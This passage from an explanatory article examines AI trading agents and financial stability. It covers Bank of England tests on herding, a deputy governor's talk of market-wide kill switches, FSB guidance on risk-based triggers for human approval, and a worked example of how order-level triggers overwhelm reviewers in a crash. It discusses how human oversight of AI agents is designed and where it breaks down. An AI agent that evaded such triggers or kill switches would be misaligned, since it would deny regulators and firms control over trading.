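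By 2026 the Bank was more worried about how quickly this could change. In April it told legislators that it was working with other countries' authorities to study how AI agents might affect trading, with tests focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The cryptocurrency agents are a small example of herding. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts, all running the same language model, bought the same token within an hour.

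In her June speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research (Breeden, 2026). She added that having a person in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic." Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called the speech a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were enough. Breeden said the Bank was exploring whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

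In August 2007, each manager who cut positions to protect one fund probably made the losses worse for others. No single fund could stop that chain of selling. A market-wide trading halt would have stopped it for a while, but it would also have trapped every fund in its existing portfolio, and somebody would have had to judge when to let trading resume.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has concentrated on individual firms. In June 2026 it proposed 12 practices for adopting AI, which it does not intend as an international standard (FSB, 2026). The final guidance, which followed in October, calls for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). CFi.CN's *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督*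 (2026) reports that the FSB also dropped earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because AI reasons differently from people and may interpret its goals in unexpected ways.

IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI in May 2026, as GFMA (2026) notes in its response to the FSB. GFMA, a trade association for financial firms, asked the FSB to keep its guidance flexible and warned against turning examples of good practice into prescriptive rules.

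The FSB's triggers would require human approval for some orders but not all, and their usefulness depends largely on what sets them off. Suppose a fund sends 5,000 orders a day, and its program must ask a person about any order in a stock that has moved more than 5 percent. On a normal day that might be 50 orders, which one person could review in under two hours at two minutes each. In a crash it might be 2,000 orders, which would take almost 67 hours. Staff would have to approve them unread or let them wait until the forecasts behind them were useless. A trigger based on the fund's total leverage or its loss for the day would give staff a single decision and more time to think about it.
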